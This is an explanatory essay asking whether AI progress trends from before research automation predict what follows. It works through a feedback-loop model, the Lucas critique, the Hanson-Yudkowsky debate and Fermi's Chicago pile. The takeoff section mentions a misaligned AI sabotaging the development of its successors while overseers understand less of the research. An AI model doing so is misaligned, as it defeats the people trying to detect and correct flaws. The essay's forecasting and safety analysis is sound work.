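# Do trends from before the automation of AI research predict what happens after it?

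## What is the automation of AI research, and why might it change the pace of progress?

The automation of AI research is the use of AI systems to do work that human AI researchers and engineers used to do. For most of the field's history, people did nearly all of that work, and in recent years AI improved quickly but at a fairly steady rate. Once AI systems do the research, AI contributes to its own improvement. Some researchers expect this to accelerate progress sharply, with years of progress happening in months, while others expect progress to continue much as before. They disagree partly about how much we can learn about progress after automation from measurements made before it.

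### What AI researchers do

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in July 2025, describes two jobs that account for most of the research at a leading AI company. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor runs for crashes, fix bugs, build datasets and look for ways to make the whole process cheaper. In practice the jobs overlap. For example, a scientist might guess that a model would learn mathematics faster if its training examples came in a different order. An engineer writes the code and trains a few small models with each order. The two then judge whether the difference is real and whether it would hold in a model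 a thousand times larger.

Progress of this kind draws on three inputs. The first is research labour, which is the work of thinking, coding and judging. The second is the computing power, or compute, that researchers use to test their ideas, often at small scale. The third is the compute used in the long final training run that produces a new model. Data also matter, but *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) counts better data as a product of research and development (R&D), along with better algorithms and code.

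AI can add to research labour far more easily than to the other two inputs. A system that writes good code adds labour as soon as a company starts using it, but it doesn't add chips. If labour became plentiful while chips stayed scarce, researchers would have more ideas than they could test, a limit that forecasters call a compute bottleneck.

### How to measure progress

Companies get better AI partly by training on more hardware and partly by using the hardware better. Software progress is the second part: improvement in algorithms, data and methods that gives more capability from the same computing power. Effective compute combines the two parts in one number:

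effective compute = training compute × efficiency gained from software progress

Suppose a new method reaches the same training loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts its training data) with half as much compute as the old one, so efficiency doubles. If the company also trains with five times as much compute, effective compute rises tenfold. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that in recent years a thousandfold rise in effective compute has produced one jump as large as that between OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, or GPT-3 and GPT-4.

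Effective compute describes what goes into a model. Describing what comes out is harder, because any single benchmark, or standard test, stops being useful once the best models score near the top. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It borrows a technique from educational testing, item response theory, which lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. The statistical model assigns each AI model *m* a capability *C*ₘ, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D*_b and a slope *a*_b. The expected score is then

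score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*_b (*C*ₘ − *D*_b)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, so the fit can put an easy test from years ago and a hard one from last month on the same scale. The scale's numbers are set by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

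Equal steps on this scale may not be equal steps in ability. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where the gap between 85 and 100 need not be the same difference in intelligence as the gap between 115 and 130. This caveat applies both to reading a straight line as steady progress and to reading a bend as acceleration.

### Uplift, and partial and full automation

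Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up researchers' labour. It depends heavily on the tasks that AI does not help with. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's week and AI makes it ten times faster. The same work then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of a week, an uplift of about 1.8. Even infinitely fast coding would raise the uplift only to 2. If AI could do 90% of the work instantly, the uplift would be at most 10, and at 99% it would be at most 100, so the last few tasks have a large effect on uplift. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. It assumes that researchers need every task in fixed proportions, which is too strict, because researchers who can produce code quickly will find ways to use more of it.

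Uplift also differs from the speed of AI progress as a whole, because labour is only one of several inputs. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, gives the example of the Manhattan Project: the bomb would not have taken half as long if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast. So if AI help doubles the pace of progress while the supply of chips grows as before, the uplift must be well above two.

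AI research is partially automated while progress still depends on people's contributions, and fully automated once removing those people would barely slow progress. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) defines full automation slightly more strictly, as a process that needs no human intervention, and notes that many people call this recursive self-improvement.

### Once round the feedback loop

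Suppose a company's newest model is good at programming. The company uses many copies of it in its own research as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. They write and debug experiments faster than the staff could, so the company can try more ideas each month. A few of the ideas work. Perhaps one reduces the compute needed for training, and another produces better mathematics problems for models to practise on. The company uses both in its next training run and gets a more capable model from the same hardware. It then uses the new model for research, including some tasks the previous model couldn't do, so the next round of research starts with more and better labour than the first.

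The training run is the slowest step, at about three months, although Davidson and colleagues point out that improving an already trained model takes much less time. Feedback through hardware is slower. AI might design a better chip, but manufacturers would then need many months to produce it in large numbers, and a new chip factory takes years to build. This is why the debate about very rapid change centres on software.

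Engineers have long relied on similar feedback, designing new chips with tools that run on the previous ones. Chan and colleagues argue that AI could be different because it would do so much of the work of making its successor. They calculate that if AI systems matched expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies now employ.

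The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument for this idea in a 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine "could design even better machines". He predicted that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave people far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

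The term intelligence explosion now refers to any AI progress that keeps accelerating because AI does the research. Good's argument has two gaps that matter for forecasting. It starts with a machine that is already better than everyone at everything, so it leaves out the years in which AI does some of the research and people do the rest. It also shows only that the machine could design a better one, not how much better or how soon. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky starts from the same passage and treats the second gap as a question about returns, meaning how much new intelligence a system gets from reinvesting the intelligence it has.

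If the returns to research are poor, automation speeds up progress only temporarily, because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists try to estimate these returns from past data. Compute for experiments may also run short, some tasks may remain hard to automate for a long time, and long training runs take time no matter how capable the researchers are.

### Gradual and fast takeoff

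Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to something far more capable. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined its speed as the time between those two points. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, finds both points hard to pin down and proposes measuring technological progress in the physical world instead. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, will happen in one calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers.

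A fast takeoff is a transition to far more capable AI within months or less. A gradual takeoff spreads the transition over years, with strong and visible intermediate stages. As Cotra describes it, even a gradual takeoff transforms the world beyond recognition within years, but the feedback has to run through robots and factories as well as software, and people see the physical signs before AI can do all of science. Cotra suspects that most sceptics about extinction risk expect no takeoff at all.

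The speed of takeoff matters a great deal if an AI system turns out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. People need time to notice the failure, find its cause and correct it, and governments may need time to respond. In a gradual takeoff, the flaw is more likely to appear first in a system too weak to do great damage, and researchers may have a year or more to study it before a much stronger system exists. In a fast takeoff, the flawed system may have helped build several successors before researchers finish investigating. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could sabotage the development of those successors. The people responsible for catching this would also understand less of the research than they do now, because they would have done less of it, and Toner and colleagues expect that outsiders might not even have access to the most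 advanced systems.

### Two readings of the smooth trends

Those who dismiss the earlier trends argue that the feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up AI research, had not started when analysts measured them. While people did nearly all the research, the pace depended on how many researchers and chips companies could add, and better AI did little to increase it. Once AI does the research, the loop could prove explosive or it could fizzle out, but the trend before automation would be the same steady curve in either case. On this view, even another decade of data from before automation would not show which outcome to expect.

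People who expect past trends to continue point out that progress stayed fairly smooth through earlier changes in how AI was developed. Companies increased training compute enormously, and for mathematics and coding they moved from training models to imitate human text towards having them practise on problems with checkable answers. Progress will therefore probably stay smooth through the automation of research too. AI also takes over some tasks years before others, so a strong feedback loop ought to show up early as a slight acceleration, well before progress becomes explosive. Some fast-takeoff stories also implied sudden leaps while people were still in charge of the research, and each year without such a leap should make those stories less credible.

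New evidence may not settle the disagreement. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, participants who expected rapid progress and participants who expected a plateau could each explain away the other's observations. If AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, those expecting a plateau saw this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those expecting rapid progress blamed poor software tools that would soon be fixed. If AI took over more research tasks, those expecting rapid progress thought the gains would compound. Those expecting a plateau replied that these tasks were the ones that are easy to specify and check, and that progress on them only meant reaching the next obstacle sooner.

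The question has become pressing because AI research is already partly automated. Chan and colleagues report, from Anthropic's own figures, that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of its R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that AI systems at OpenAI routinely finish research tasks that would take staff days.

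This is still partial automation. The AI Security Institute notes that people set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and AI may account for less than a quarter of the progress if it took over the easiest quarter of the work first. But the pace may already have changed. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimates that the company's recent rate of improvement is about twice the earlier one, with wide uncertainty, and attributes most of the increase to AI. A forecast that extends today's capability curve is therefore based on a trend that already includes some of the effect of AI speeding up AI research.

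## When does a past trend stop being a guide to the future?

Extending a trend may give the best forecast available as long as the process behind it keeps working the same way, even if the forecaster doesn't know what determines the slope. If the process changes, the slope may change too, and more data from before the change won't show by how much. Economists ran into this problem in the 1970s and later tested one of their own solutions to it.

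### The Lucas critique

Economists had long noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a pattern known as the Phillips curve. They built it into large statistical models, which implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that the models could not support this conclusion, however well they fitted past data.

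His example starts with a firm that sees the price of its product rise. If customers want more of that product in particular, the firm should make more of it. If all prices are rising together, it shouldn't. The firm can't tell which is happening, so it assumes a bit of both and raises production somewhat. In simplified form, the whole economy then follows the equation

output = normal output + *b* × (inflation − expected inflation)

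Suppose inflation has averaged 2% for years and everyone expects 2%. In a year when it reaches 4%, firms mistake part of the rise for extra demand and produce more. An economist who plots many such years will find that output reliably rises with inflation. If the government then holds inflation at 4% for good, firms come to expect 4%, the gap between actual and expected inflation falls to zero, and output returns to normal. The slope *b* can also change, because firms respond less to a price rise if the general price level has become more erratic.

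More data would not have helped, because Lucas stressed that his argument did not depend on errors in the estimates. He compared the true relationship before a policy change with the true relationship after it, and the difference can be large. Two other economists had estimated how much a tax credit stimulates investment, implicitly assuming that firms expected the credit to be permanent. Lucas calculated that a credit that typically lasted one year and then disappeared for five would have about 4.5 times that effect.

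Lucas thought his critique mattered only occasionally for short-term forecasting. Forecasters kept their models accurate by ignoring old data and adjusting the equations after a run of errors. But if a model's parameters keep drifting, its errors can be small a few months ahead and still grow without limit over longer periods. By the same reasoning, success in predicting the next round of AI benchmark scores is little evidence of how scores will behave once AI does the research.

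### What drives the curve?

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, applies the critique to technological progress. He describes meeting the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose graph of Moore's law (the regular doubling of computing power) continued smoothly past the point where a $1,000 computer would be a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky asked why the pace would stay the same once such machines existed. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going.

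Yudkowsky argues that chips improved because engineers worked out how to make better ones, so the pace depended on how fast engineers think. If the engineers ran on computers themselves, a forecast as naive as extending the past trend would be that computing speed doubles in 18 months, then in 9, then in 4.5, and becomes infinite after 36 months. He doesn't believe those numbers, but he does believe that progress would speed up. He imagines minds that think a million times faster than people, getting through a year of thought in 31 seconds, and finds it strange to suppose that they would still need 18 months to design the next chip.

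The opposing approach, which psychologists call the outside view, is to ask how similar cases turned out and ignore the details of the present one. In experiments, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by recalling when they finished last year than by imagining each step. Yudkowsky accepts the method for projects that closely resemble earlier ones, but he expects it to do worse when the new case differs from the old cases more than they differ from one another. He also treats disagreement over which cases count as similar as a warning sign. Kurzweil chose Moore's law as the comparison, the economist Robin Hanson chose earlier jumps in economic growth, such as the one that came with industry, and one online commenter chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which has come true.

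### Hanson's case for tested concepts

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a series of blog posts in which the two debated in 2008. They agreed that machine intelligence would have enormous effects, but disagreed about whether a single AI might go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be above 10%. He attributed the difference to the concepts each of them trusted.

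In the post "Test Near, Apply Far", Hanson argues that new theories are so easy to invent that plausibility alone counts for little. If someone explains the vast empty regions of the universe by proposing a new kind of matter that fills them, we should ask where that matter might turn up nearby, and believe the theory about distant space only after it has passed tests there. Remote subjects offer few chances to catch an error, so Hanson calls them "just the wrong place to try new things". Yudkowsky had built much of his case on his own ideas about optimisation. Hanson preferred concepts from the study of economic growth, which thousands of researchers had tried out on real economies for decades.

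Hanson does not argue for simply extending past trends. He gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that his own series of historical growth rates would fail to continue. In another post he says that every forecast ignores most details and keeps a few. We need a hammer's length and weight to work out how hard it hits, but its colour and texture to judge how it would look on a wall. He argues that neither set of features is deeper and that we should use whichever has proved useful for the purpose. He maintains this position in a later essay, *Vet Abstractions*, where his main criticism of discussions of AI risk is that they use untested abstractions. He recommends checking each abstraction against many examples.

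Yudkowsky had two good replies. He asked which concepts, tested only on the world before humans, would have predicted what human intelligence went on to do. Hanson conceded that an observer at the time might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. Yudkowsky also pointed out that the same data can fit several concepts equally well. The history of chips fits a rule that computing power grows with time, a rule that it grows with investment, and a rule that it grows with the thinking researchers put in. Time, money and human thought all increased together, so the past record can't favour one rule over the others. The rules give different predictions only when something other than humans does the thinking.

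Yudkowsky asked Hanson which tested concept could show what would happen if researchers ran on computers. Hanson offered a growth model of his own, which he called early and crude. Yudkowsky objected that it left out minds faster than human ones, and asked how many new assumptions a standard model could take on before Hanson would call it untested. Hanson never gave a number, but he agreed that a model might reasonably treat researchers' speed separately from their quantity. By this point they were arguing about which causal model to use, and neither was defending simple extrapolation from past trends.

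A causal model is not automatically safer, though. In *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) tested the kind of model that economists had built in response to Lucas. They used American data from 1966 to 1997, when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, changed policy several times. One model derived inflation and output from the choices of forward-looking firms and households, so in principle it should have survived each change. A simpler model predicted inflation and output mostly from their own past values. At the known dates of policy changes, the forward-looking model failed the stability tests and the simpler one passed. When the economists searched for the most likely date of a break instead, the simpler model also failed, but less badly than the forward-looking one.

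That result supports Hanson, because a crude model fitted better than a theoretically superior one. But Estrella and Fuhrer also note that the policy changes may have been too small to make the simple model fail, and that a model which survived past changes may not survive new ones. Replacing the people who do the research is a much larger change than a new interest-rate policy. Yudkowsky therefore has the stronger argument about direction, because if research labour helps drive progress, much more of it should speed progress up. He has not shown that the acceleration would be explosive, which depends on quantities we have to measure.

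### A toy model of the feedback loop

A small model makes those quantities explicit. It is an illustration and not a forecast. Let *g* be the yearly growth rate of software efficiency, which stands here for how good AI is. Let *n* be the rate at which research effort would grow if AI gave no help, because companies hire people and buy chips. Now suppose that AI which is 1% better raises research effort by *f*%. Effort then grows at the rate

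*n* + *fg*

The returns to research, *r*, are the number of times that software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. In steady growth, cumulative input grows as fast as yearly effort, so

*g* = *r*(*n* + *fg*)

Without any feedback, *f* would be zero and the pace would be *g*₀ = *rn*. Solving for *g* gives

*g* = *g*₀ / (1 − *rf*)

The product *rf* is the loop gain, *k*. A 1% improvement in AI raises research effort by *f*%, which in time improves AI by a further *rf*%, or *k*%. That improvement feeds back in the same way, adding *k*²%, then *k*³%, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total settles at 1/(1 − *k*) times the original improvement. If *k* is 1 or more, the additions never shrink and growth has no steady rate. Yudkowsky borrowed the symbol from nuclear physics, where *k* is the number of neutrons that each neutron goes on to produce.

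While AI helps with only a few research tasks, *f* is close to zero. Once AI does all the research, *f* might be about 1, because doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The table shows the steady pace of progress as a multiple of *g*₀, for both poor and good returns.

| Effect of better AI on research effort (*f*) | Pace if *r* = 0.5 | Pace if *r* = 1.5 |
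|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | no steady rate |

Yudkowsky argues that if improving chips had become harder fast enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers should have made slower than exponential progress. In the model, this holds only if research effort stays constant. But Intel's effort grew exponentially, as Yudkowsky notes, and with such growth even *r* = 0.5 gives a steady exponential trend. Full automation then only doubles the trend's rate. A smooth exponential trend in the past is therefore compatible with either column of the table.

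### Three different claims about past data

People who dismiss the earlier trends often treat as one three claims that need separate answers: that the data can't show how strong the feedback loop is, that the data can't show when it will close, and that the numbers may change when it does.

The claim about strength is right for the early years. At *f* = 0.02, the pace of progress with good returns differs from the pace with poor returns by only 2%. No one measures AI progress that precisely, and a slightly larger hiring round would have a bigger effect than the loop. Even a decade of such data would be only weak evidence for one value of *r* over the other. But the difference grows quickly with *f*. At *f* = 0.2, the loop adds 11% to the pace with poor returns and 43% with good returns. At *f* = 0.5, the pace with good returns is three times the pace with poor returns, and at *f* = 0.67 the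 loop gain with good returns reaches 1. The pace of progress therefore becomes useful evidence about *r* well before full automation.

Two complications make that information harder to use. First, the table gives the pace after growth has settled, which takes time. If *n* is 35% a year and *f* rises from zero to 0.5, then two years later the paces are only about 1.1 and 1.6 times *g*₀. If automation went from slight to complete within a year, analysts would have little time to see the difference. Second, analysts can infer only the loop gain, *k*, from the pace. If the pace settles at twice *g*₀, then *k* = 0.5, which is consistent with either *r* = 0.5 and *f* = 1 or *r* = 1.5 and *f* = 0.33. To distinguish these cases, analysts would have to measure separately how much AI adds to research effort.

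An analyst can also estimate *r* without any feedback. Since *g*₀ = *rn*, *r* is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubled three times while cumulative research input doubled twice, *r* was 1.5. Data from before automation can therefore be informative about the loop's eventual strength, even when the loop's effect on the pace of progress was too small to see. However, economists' estimates of *r* have problems of their own.

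When the loop will close depends on how *f* changes over time, and we can learn almost nothing about that from a smooth curve of AI progress. While the loop gain is near zero, the curve looks the same whether *f* will reach 0.5 next year or in thirty years. Better evidence comes from tracking which research tasks AI does, how much faster the staff work, and what still needs a person. The steep rise during 2026 in the share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI does with little supervision suggests how fast this can change.

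The possibility closest to Lucas's concern is that the numbers themselves change, and perfect measurement would not remove it. Suppose analysts knew for certain that *r* was 1.5 while people did the research. Once AI did the research, a compute bottleneck might make each doubling of effort bring less progress than before. If *r* fell to 0.5 under full automation, the pace in the model would settle at two thirds of what it was before automation, whereas the model predicts an explosion if *r* stays at 1.5. The old figure could equally be too low, if AI systems were better than people at choosing experiments. Lucas's remedy was to estimate how behaviour changes with policy instead of assuming that it stays fixed. For AI, that means estimating how *r* changes as AI takes over more of the work, which researchers can begin to do only while people and AI systems share it.

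## What does a nuclear pile before criticality reveal, and how far does the analogy hold?

A well-known argument against trusting trends from before automation comes from nuclear physics. In late 1942, physicists in Chicago stacked uranium and graphite into a pile that could not sustain a chain reaction until they added one more layer. Yudkowsky uses the episode to show that a small change may produce completely different behaviour. But the physicists had predicted at about which layer this would happen, using measurements on the unfinished pile.

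### Fission and the multiplication factor

A neutron can split the nucleus of a uranium atom in two, a process called fission. Each fission releases energy and, on average, between two and three new neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Many of these neutrons don't, because they escape from the pile or because nuclei absorb them without splitting.

The neutron multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another fission. When *k* is below 1, the pile is subcritical. For example, if 1,000 nuclei split and *k* is 0.5, the next generation has 500 fissions, the one after it has 250, and the reaction soon dies out. At *k* = 1 the pile is critical, and each generation is as large as the last. Above 1 it is supercritical, and the number of fissions keeps growing.

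Builders can raise *k* by surrounding the uranium with graphite, which slows neutrons down and makes them more likely to split uranium. Purer materials also raise *k* because they absorb fewer neutrons. A larger pile does too, because a neutron released near the middle has more uranium to pass through before it can escape. Cadmium lowers *k*, and it absorbs neutrons so readily that a strip of it can slow the reaction.

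### Chicago Pile-1

Enrico Fermi's team built Chicago Pile-1 as a flattened ball of graphite bricks, with lumps of uranium and uranium oxide in alternate layers. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) puts the critical point at about the 56th layer. The team stopped after the 57th. With all the cadmium out, *k* was about 1.0006, so 10,000 fissions led to 10,006 more.

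The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), which draws on interviews with people who were there, describes the reactor's first run on 2 December 1942. At 10:37 a.m., Fermi told George Weil, who was working the last control rod, to pull it partway out. The neutron counters clicked faster, and a pen tracing the intensity moved up. Fermi pointed to where the line on the graph would level off, and a few minutes later it did. Weil pulled the rod out further in steps, and each time the intensity rose and then settled, as Fermi had predicted. A safety rod then shut the pile down because its trigger was set too low, and everyone went to lunch. At 3:25 p.m., Fermi ordered the rod out another foot and told his colleague Arthur Compton that this time the line would keep climbing.

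Histories disagree about how long the chain reaction in Chicago Pile-1 kept growing. The Department of Energy gives 28 minutes, but notes that the accepted starting time is now 3:36, which would leave 17. Argonne National Laboratory treats the 28 minutes as the time the pile took to reach a self-sustaining reaction. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Chicago Pile-1* (2016) and Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015) both put the run at under five minutes.

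Fermi's figures rule out a 28-minute run with the intensity doubling every minute. He reports that the intensity doubled about every minute with all the cadmium out, and that the first run ended at about half a watt. Such a run would have multiplied the intensity about 270 million times. By Fermi's conversion from detector readings to power, the pile would have had to start far below the level he measured when it was only 15 layers high. Either the run was much shorter, or the rod was still partly in and the intensity grew more slowly, but his figures can't settle which.

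### Yudkowsky's argument from the pile

Yudkowsky told the story in 2008 in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, one of his posts in the debate with Hanson. A chain reaction is smooth in one sense, as we might expect of a process that repeats the same step over and over. But at *k* = 0.9994 the intensity levels off, while at 1.0006 it grows until something stops it. Yudkowsky writes that students at the university would have been in danger if Fermi had assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56.

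He gives the doubling time as two minutes, but that is probably what Fermi calls the relaxation time, in which the intensity grows about 2.7-fold. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, also treats the relaxation time as the doubling time. The argument works with either figure.

Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact. The reaction in a uranium pile grows at a rate that physicists can calculate, whereas nobody can make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. But he thought that if improvements regularly led to more improvements, we could ignore the details and ask how many each one produced on average, which is the loop gain in the toy model.

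Yudkowsky returned to the pile in a written dialogue with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Christiano had argued that before we have incredibly powerful AI, we will have AI that is merely very powerful. Yudkowsky replied that an almost critical pile existed "one hour earlier" than the first critical one, and that people had built nuclear systems before that, but with little net power output. He made a similar remark about the Wright brothers' prototypes. He argued that physics is continuous but doesn't always produce results that look smooth to people, so a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact.

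Yudkowsky's analogy to the pile is easy to confuse with a different argument, about the power of nuclear weapons. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that in 1940 no one had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as potent. The jump happened because engineers switched from chemical reactions to nuclear ones, which release far more energy, and no reactions fall in between. Grace sees no obvious counterpart in AI. The behaviour of a single pile near *k* = 1 explains very little of the jump, since even steady progress from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first bomb would have equalled about a thousand years of ordinary progress each year. The history of explosives therefore gives us little reason to expect abrupt progress in AI, so Yudkowsky's analogy has to rest on the pile alone.

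### What the readings showed before criticality

The team's measurements show that the approach to criticality was visible for much longer than an hour. Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, so even a subcritical pile has a weak, steady source. Each source neutron leads on average to *k* neutrons in the next generation, *k*² in the one after that, and so on. The total is the multiplication

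*M* = 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

which is the same sum as in the toy model. When *k* is 0.5, 0.9 or 0.99, the pile multiplies its source 2, 10 or 100 times. At Yudkowsky's 0.9994 it does so nearly 1,700 times. A pile just short of critical produces almost no power, but anyone with a neutron counter can tell that it is very different from a small heap of uranium.

The raw readings were still a poor guide to what would happen next. Every night during construction, Fermi's team left indium foil near the centre of the pile, and the next morning measured how radioactive it had become. The table gives some of these readings (*A*, in counts per minute) and the pile's effective radius (*R*, in centimetres).

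| Layers | *A* | *R*²/*A* |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 25 | 148 | 270 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | grows without limit | – |

The reading grew by an average of 13% a layer between layers 15 and 25, 11% between layers 25 and 36, and about 12% between layers 36 and 45. Someone who knew no physics would have seen a steady exponential trend for 30 layers and predicted a reading of about 5,500 at layer 57. But growth sped up to 22% a layer and then 41%, and at layer 57 only the safety rods limited the intensity.

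The last column gives a much better warning. A bigger pile has a higher reading at its centre even if its materials could never sustain a reaction at a practical size. Fermi knew that if *k* would only just reach 1 in an infinitely large pile, *A* would rise in proportion to *R*², and *R*²/*A* would stay constant. Dividing *R*² by *A* therefore removes the growth that comes from size alone. As the real pile approached criticality, *A* rose towards infinity and *R*²/*A* fell towards zero, so the team could extend the falling curve to predict which layer would make the pile critical. Smyth calls the plot of the raw readings "less useful but more direct and dramatic".

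The forecasts improved as the pile grew. A straight line through the values at layers 15 and 25 reaches zero at about layer 48. A line through the values at layers 36 and 45 reaches zero at layer 53, and one through those at layers 51 and 54 reaches it at layer 56. The early forecasts were off by several layers, but they showed that a threshold was coming and erred on the safe side by placing it too early.

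Calculations made before construction were less accurate. The team had measured *k* for each combination of materials in smaller test piles, and according to the Department of Energy they built thirty subcritical piles before the final one. Even so, Smyth reports that the pile became critical at three quarters of the height given by the most cautious estimates. Fermi traced the discrepancy to an error of 0.003 or 0.004 in the test values. When *k* is close to 1, an error that small can greatly change the predicted threshold. The team used readings from the growing pile to correct the forecast in time.

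The pile therefore gives us good reason to distrust a smooth output curve, but it doesn't show that data from before a threshold contain no information about it.

### Delayed neutrons and the speed of the reaction

When Weil pulled the rod out for the last time, *k* passed 1 and the reaction grew slowly. Nearly all the neutrons from a fission, called prompt neutrons, appear at once. But about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium fission are delayed, mostly by seconds to a minute, because they come from the decay of fragments of the split nuclei. In Fermi's pile *k* exceeded 1 by only 0.06%. The prompt neutrons alone would have given a *k* of about 0.994, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrived.

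Without that delay, the pile would have been very hard to control. A generation of prompt neutrons in a graphite pile lasts roughly a thousandth of a second, so with the same *k* the intensity would have doubled in just over a second. Instead, Fermi found the pile easy to run by hand. With one of the control strips a centimetre beyond its critical position, the relaxation time was about four hours. To hold the intensity steady, an operator only had to move the rod a centimetre or two now and then, mainly to compensate for changes in air pressure. The team had built an automatic regulator but hardly used it.

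A second threshold, called prompt criticality, comes when *k* exceeds 1 by the delayed share, at about 1.0065. The prompt neutrons can then sustain the reaction by themselves. Above this threshold, which nuclear weapons must cross to work, the reaction doesn't have to wait for the delayed neutrons and can grow far faster than anyone can react.

For AI, this means a loop gain above 1 doesn't by itself imply a fast takeoff. The speed also depends on how far the gain is above 1 and how long each trip round the loop takes. If each trip returns 1.1 times what went in, the effect doubles in about seven trips. That is nearly two years if a trip takes three months, as a large training run does, but seven weeks if it takes a week. People who expect a fast takeoff therefore need to argue both that the gain will exceed 1 and that the cycle will be short.

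### Where the analogy breaks down

Fermi had a tested theory. Albert Wattenberg, a member of the team, stresses that the pile was "a quantitative experiment" and credits Fermi with choosing every cautious step (*The Birth of the Nuclear Age*, 1993). Each time Weil moved the rod, Fermi could say in advance where the pile's activity would level off, but no one can say this about AI progress after each new model. Readers of *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* argued about this in the comments. One thought that Hanson was more like Fermi than Yudkowsky was, because he was predicting from a well-established body of theory. Another replied that Fermi had described a precise mechanism and confirmed its predictions by experiment, whereas Hanson had drawn a rough line through a few historical events and Yudkowsky had yet to produce a mathematical model.

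The number of neutrons in a pile can also grow or shrink without changing *k*, because the pile's materials set *k* and neutrons don't add uranium. In simple models of self-improvement, a single quantity, AI capability, both grows and determines how fast it grows. As AI gets better, it can do more of the research, which raises *f* and therefore the loop gain. A fire is a closer comparison, since burning produces the heat that sets more fuel alight, and Fermi later compared the chain reaction to a rubbish heap that catches fire by itself. AI may be harder to manage than a pile in this respect, because its progress might raise its own gain past 1, while a subcritical pile stays subcritical until someone changes it.

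People controlled *k* from outside the pile and could lower it quickly. Any one of the cadmium strips was enough to make the pile subcritical, and the safety rods took about two seconds to go in. An AI company could cut the computing power it gives to AI researchers, but it has no such control over its competitors.

Research uses up good ideas much faster than the pile used up uranium. At half a watt, the pile split about 16 billion atoms a second, and at that rate its fissile uranium would have lasted more than a billion years, so each generation of neutrons passed through practically the same material as the one before. If research gets harder fast enough, the loop gain falls, and an explosion that has already begun could die out.

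Finally, compute does not multiply as neutrons do. A fission releases more neutrons, each of which can split another nucleus without further help, and at these intensities they hardly compete for anything. A better algorithm adds no chips, so any extra AI researchers it makes possible have to share the same hardware for their experiments.

Some of these differences make an explosion less likely than the pile suggests, while the second makes it harder to control. Mathematically, a process can still look steady while its gain approaches 1, but these differences mean that evidence for a threshold in AI has to come from AI research itself.

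### What could play the part of *R*²/*A* in AI research?

A useful statistic would have to remove the growth that would have happened anyway, as *R*² did for the pile. In the toy model, that means dividing *g*₀, the pace without feedback, by the actual pace *g*:

*g*₀/*g* = 1 − *rf*

The ratio is 1 when there is no feedback. If it falls to zero, growth has no steady rate. As with the pile's curve, analysts can plot the ratio against a quantity they can track, in this case *f*, the effect of better AI on research effort.

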